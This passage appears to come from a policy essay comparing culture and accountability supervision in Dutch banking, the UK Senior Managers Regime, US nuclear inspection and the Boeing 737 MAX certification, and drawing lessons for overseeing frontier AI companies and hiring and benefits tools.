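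No Dutch law forbids a dominant chief executive, so DNB works mostly by persuasion. Its examiners can return to check progress, pass concerns to the bank's regular supervisors and, if a board refuses to recognise a serious problem, demand action at short notice. DNB reports that some of its examinations have led to the dismissal of board members. It also has a separate power to decide whether a director is fit for the job. DNB staff told Conley and colleagues that the examinations did not feed directly into those decisions, but many bankers believed they did. A lawyer who advised boards thought far less would have changed without this threat. If the lawyer is right, DNB's persuasion depends on its power to judge directors unfit, and bankers have reason to complain that DNB enforces standards no legislature has approved.

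Banks can stage the board meetings that examiners observe. One chief executive said his board settled its disagreements beforehand because it feared the examiners would misread them, and a consultant said some clients postponed sensitive topics. Other bankers doubted that anyone could keep up an act for long. DNB uses observation mainly to confirm its impressions from interviews and surveys.

There is little evidence that the examinations work. An independent consultancy sought the views of experts, officials and board members of nine institutions, and reported mostly positive reactions. Conley and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including DNB's own staff, and called the tangible effect unproven. These opinions cannot show whether the examined banks later took fewer reckless risks than similar unexamined banks.

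In *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023), DNB concluded that much had improved at banks, although board members should devote more time to reflection. But it also reported that existing concerns had prompted most of the examinations. Banks that a supervisor examines at their worst will often look better a few years later, whatever the supervisor does. To test whether examinations themselves lead to improvement, DNB could select banks that concern it equally, examine them in random order, and compare those it has examined with those still waiting.

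Finsia, an Australian professional body for finance, reported that DNB's team of 13 experts had made 100 assessments in eight years, or about one a month. A team of that size could cover the few frontier AI companies, but not the makers of every hiring and benefits tool.

### Making named executives answerable

Britain relied more on personal responsibility. A parliamentary commission had found that senior bankers avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required each bank to state in writing which executive is responsible for which area, such as finance or technology. Regulators approve senior managers in advance and can fine a manager if something goes wrong in her area, but only if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

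The case of Carlos Abarca shows what "reasonable steps" means in practice. He was chief information officer of TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018. The system failed immediately, and TSB needed until December to restore normal service. Abarca had assured the board that the main supplier was ready without making sure that the bank had enough evidence. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of the two regulators that run the regime, fined him £81,620. An AI executive who tells her board that a model is ready for release, based on a summary she never questioned, would be in much the same position.

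The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) found that about 95% of the firms and senior managers that answered its survey saw positive changes in behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the 120 firms surveyed were less than a tenth of the industry, but a random sample of that size would put the true figure within about four percentage points. It matters more that the firms were answering their own regulator, a limitation the PRA acknowledges. A separate survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, found that the share of bank staff who believed their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The survey had no comparison group outside the regime, so the rise could have other causes.

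The enforcement figures are ambiguous. In about four and a half years, firms notified the PRA only 16 times that they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking conduct rules, out of about 7,850 senior management roles. Misconduct may have been rare, or firms may have let people leave quietly, since only formal discipline triggers the duty to report. The PRA had never formally rejected a candidate, but firms withdrew 98 applications in one year, some perhaps because they expected a refusal. Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* reported that the other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, had opened 34 investigations. Few penalties do not necessarily mean that the regime has failed, because the PRA uses it mainly to ask which manager will fix a problem. Around 70% of PRA supervisors said that the regime helped them hold individuals to account.

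Certification, the part of the regime that covers most people, has lasted less well. Banks must certify every year that staff below senior managers are fit for their jobs, if those jobs could cause significant harm. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that firms described thousands of individual assessments and that several respondents called the certificate a formality. The government wants to halve the regime's burden, and in October regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people (EconoTimes, *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People*, 2026). They would also let firms appoint some senior managers without prior approval, which lawyers warn could let in "bad apples" (Law360, *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*).

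Firms have an interest in cheaper rules, but they seem to be describing symbolic compliance. For AI companies, naming the few people who approve releases would make more sense than certifying every engineer.

### Inspecting safety culture at nuclear plants

The term "safety culture" spread after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In *Safety Culture* (1991), an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency defined it as the characteristics and attitudes that give safety issues the attention they deserve, as an overriding priority. A 2011 policy statement by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists nine traits of a good safety culture, including a questioning attitude and a workplace where people feel free to raise concerns. The statement is not binding, so an inspector cannot penalise a plant simply for lacking a questioning attitude.

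NRC inspectors look for problems in a plant's safety culture by tracing the causes of faults. The NRC usually stations at least two inspectors permanently at each plant. If they find a safety valve in the wrong position, they ask why, and may learn that a worker followed an unclear instruction without questioning it. They record the cause under a standard heading, and if the same heading keeps recurring, the NRC treats it as a sign of a wider problem. When a plant's performance declines, the NRC can ask for an independent assessment of its culture. It assesses the culture of the worst performers itself, through interviews, focus groups and observation. It can also order a reactor to stay shut.

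Plants also survey their own staff, and a manager can improve the answers by running a safety campaign just beforehand. A manager can also dispute an inspector's account of a fault so that the fault counts as one worker's slip.

A regulator can also be too impressed by a good record. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held in the cooling water. Staff had seen signs of the leak for years, while the NRC regarded the plant as a good performer. The plant stayed shut for about two years, and the NRC later gave culture more weight in its inspections.

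### Whether a better safety climate prevents accidents

Researchers usually measure safety climate, meaning how employees perceive their organisation's commitment to safety. Questionnaires can capture these perceptions more easily than the deeper beliefs that make up a culture. In *Workplace Safety* (2009), Christian and colleagues combined many earlier studies and found a correlation of about −0.39 between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries. A group with an above-average climate therefore has roughly a 63% chance of having fewer accidents than the average group, compared with 50% if climate and accidents were unrelated.

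But accidents also affect the answers. Workers who have just seen a colleague hurt will probably rate their employer's commitment to safety lower. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus and colleagues, 2010) therefore separated studies that related an organisation's climate to later injuries from studies that related injuries to later climate. The correlation was about −0.24 in the first group and about −0.29 in the second, so injuries predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke (2006) was more favourable to climate as a predictor, because it found a consistent link only in studies that measured climate first.

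A correlation of −0.24 means climate accounts for about 6% of the variation in injuries. Even that 6% may not be an effect of climate, because dangerous work could both worsen employees' perceptions this year and injure them next year. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed staff at 63 US nuclear sites and found links between safety culture and several measures of plant safety, some of them taken a year later. Such surveys can help a regulator decide where to look, but a bad score is weak grounds for a penalty.

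The meta-analyses mostly count ordinary injuries such as falls, which are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. When the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people, executives were on board partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time accident. A clean record can also be false. The psychologist Cristina Banks warned, at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting accidents. The link would be even harder to measure in AI companies, because the people a model harms rarely work there.

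### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty data from a sensor led a program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not overcome it. Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing had updated an old design to compete with Airbus, partly so that airlines would not have to pay for simulator training. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, and MCAS was meant to compensate. Boeing made the program more powerful during development but let it depend on one sensor.

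The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to approve the aircraft, but Boeing employees acting as its representatives did much of the safety analysis. The FAA has delegated work in this way for decades because it cannot employ enough engineers to check every part. But the representatives worked for the regulator while Boeing paid their salaries. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that 39% of those who answered an internal Boeing survey in 2016 had perceived undue pressure. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he considered the result catastrophic. Some of the representatives knew this, but the FAA did not learn of it before the crashes.

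The FAA also failed to provide outside scrutiny. According to Barkett and colleagues, decades of mostly successful cooperation had replaced independent checks, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It could have grounded the aircraft, but it let them fly while Boeing worked on the fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

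In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose for this work and banned interference with them. In 2024, an expert panel created by the same law still found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and other staff on safety culture.

### Incident reports and accident investigations

Aviation also has two sources of information that depend less on the manufacturer. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA since 1976. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless a crime or an accident was involved. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of both the FAA and the industry, investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

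| | Delegated certification | Protected reporting | Independent investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders observe | Analyses and tests that the manufacturer's staff pass on | Mistakes and near misses that people choose to report | Wreckage, records and witnesses after an accident |
| What they can compel | The FAA can refuse approval or ground an aircraft | Nothing, because reports are voluntary | The NTSB can demand evidence but only recommend changes |
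| How firms can game it | Put pressure on representatives or leave out a bad result | Discourage staff from reporting anything embarrassing | Use their role as technical advisers to steer blame towards pilots |

Protected reporting reveals common small errors before they combine into a disaster, while an investigation can explain a rare disaster after it happens. Barkett and colleagues propose a body like the NTSB for AI, but the case for a counterpart to NASA's reporting system seems at least as good. If OpenAI had more than 80 incidents, as California alleges, there is plenty to learn from one company alone. But when a company reports an incident under California's law, the state could use the report as evidence against it. A separate body could take reports from individual engineers, remove their names and look for patterns across companies. It should not protect executives who knowingly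 ignored a danger.

### What AI regulators would be missing

These tools developed in industries with conditions that AI has only in part.

| Condition | Banking, nuclear power and aviation | Frontier AI | Hiring and benefits tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | Detailed, though not for bank culture | Companies set their own risk limits | Mostly still in preparation |
| Accident data | Long records of failures and near misses | Few public records, and no catastrophe to study | Many errors, but few that anyone traces |
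| Expert inspectors | Established, though the FAA relied heavily on Boeing | Scarce outside the companies | Many authorities are new to the task |
| Stable technology | Reactor and aircraft designs last for decades | New models every few months | Varies, and many tools build on changing models |
| Licences | Regulators can withdraw permission to operate | No general licence, but the AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | No general licence, but EU authorities will be able to order a tool off the market |

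Not every tool needs all five. Nuclear regulators have few meltdowns to learn from, so they rely on faults that stopped well short of one. DNB has managed without an agreed standard for what makes a good board. A rule that makes named executives responsible needs no accident data, so it would be among the easiest to copy.

Supervising culture also depends less on stable technology than certification does. A frontier company may release three models in a year while the same people approve all of them in the same way. At the National Academies workshop, Mark Peters of the research organisation Battelle suggested adapting nuclear safety frameworks to AI. An inspector could trace each fault to a cause, as the NRC does, even if the design keeps changing.

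Expertise and licences are harder to replace. If most people who understand frontier models work for the companies, a regulator may have to rely on them as the FAA relied on Boeing. Regulators in other industries can back their softer tools with strong powers, such as closing a reactor or refusing to approve a director. Withdrawing a model is a weaker threat because the company can still build the next one.

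### Internal audit at frontier AI companies

Internal audit is one way to bring expertise closer to the decision. Internal auditors work for a company and report to its board on whether its controls work. They are common in banks and listed companies, and the EU's code of practice already allows them to fill its assurance role. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines what these auditors would check at a frontier AI company.

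Auditors could examine AI developers at three levels. They would check the model itself by asking whether tests really reveal dangerous abilities and whether safeguards block harmful outputs. This is the most direct approach, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a launch and goes out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. Auditors would also check the surrounding systems, including access to unreleased models, monitoring and incident response. At the governance level, they would check who can approve a release and who can override an objection. Governance audits are cheaper and remain valid for longer, but they cannot reveal that a model is dangerous if the tests missed it.

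Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside assurance at these companies covered governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks. They favour pairing a chief auditor inside the company with specialists from outside. The chief auditor could see the most sensitive information and give the specialists only what they need. Major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss most release decisions unless the auditors also made quick checks between full reviews.

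These are design proposals, and nobody has yet shown that internal audit makes frontier AI safer. Banks had internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis, and they did not prevent it. An auditor may hesitate to criticise executives who influence her career, and a board may ignore her report. An auditor might have given Natasha McCauley and OpenAI's other former directors information they could trust, but not more authority. A regulator could strengthen internal audit by reading the reports and asking the company why it rejected a recommendation.

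### Objections to inspecting attitudes

DNB's experience supports the objection that nobody can measure culture reliably. It tried a numerical measure in an early pilot and abandoned it, and its staff now rely on judgement. Steven Maijoor, its chair of supervision, is wary of too much focus on culture and prefers to look at behaviour and how governance affects it, according to Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision*. Behaviour is easier to check, since an examiner can establish whether a board heard any objections before it approved a product. DNB could test its judgement by having two teams examine the same boards separately. If the teams often disagreed, DNB's findings would be a poor basis for removing anyone.

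Another objection is that inspecting attitudes intrudes on staff and teaches them to conform. At the National Academies workshop, the psychologist Tara Behrend described students training with an AI system for surgery who feared that it would record their mistakes, so they behaved unnaturally and the training suffered. An adviser to Dutch banks told Conley and colleagues that everyone now looked to DNB for instructions. Engineers at an AI company could learn to voice a few safe doubts to satisfy the inspector. Regulators can reduce the intrusion by studying decisions and group results instead of scoring individuals' beliefs, but they cannot remove it entirely because they still have to ask people what they thought at the time.

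Personal liability may also make people defensive. Hodges (2020), in *Science Based Regulation in Financial Services*, argues that deterrence has a poor record of preventing repeated failures, and that a culture-based approach may do better if regulators do not undermine it by also relying on deterrence. The lawyer who thought Dutch boards changed mainly because directors feared for their positions would disagree. So far there is little sign of the harm Hodges fears. In a British survey of bank staff published by the Financial Services Culture Board, 27% said in 2017 that they would worry about the consequences of raising concerns, down from 29% in 2016, the year the Senior Managers Regime began. The drop is small, and the figures cover only the regime's first year or so.

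Australia introduced similar rules for bank executives. Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, studied these rules through a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organisations. In an early account of the findings, Sheedy reported that executives who felt more accountable did not suffer more excessive stress. Stress was associated with a gap between the culture their company professed and the one they experienced. But executives who are not overly stressed can still act defensively, for example by asking for more paperwork or avoiding written estimates of risk.

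Aviation eases the conflict by treating honest mistakes differently from failures of responsibility. The same distinction would protect a data scientist who promptly reports that she miscalculated the fraud tool's error rate for disabled claimants, but not an executive who told the city that the tool was fair without asking whether anyone had checked.
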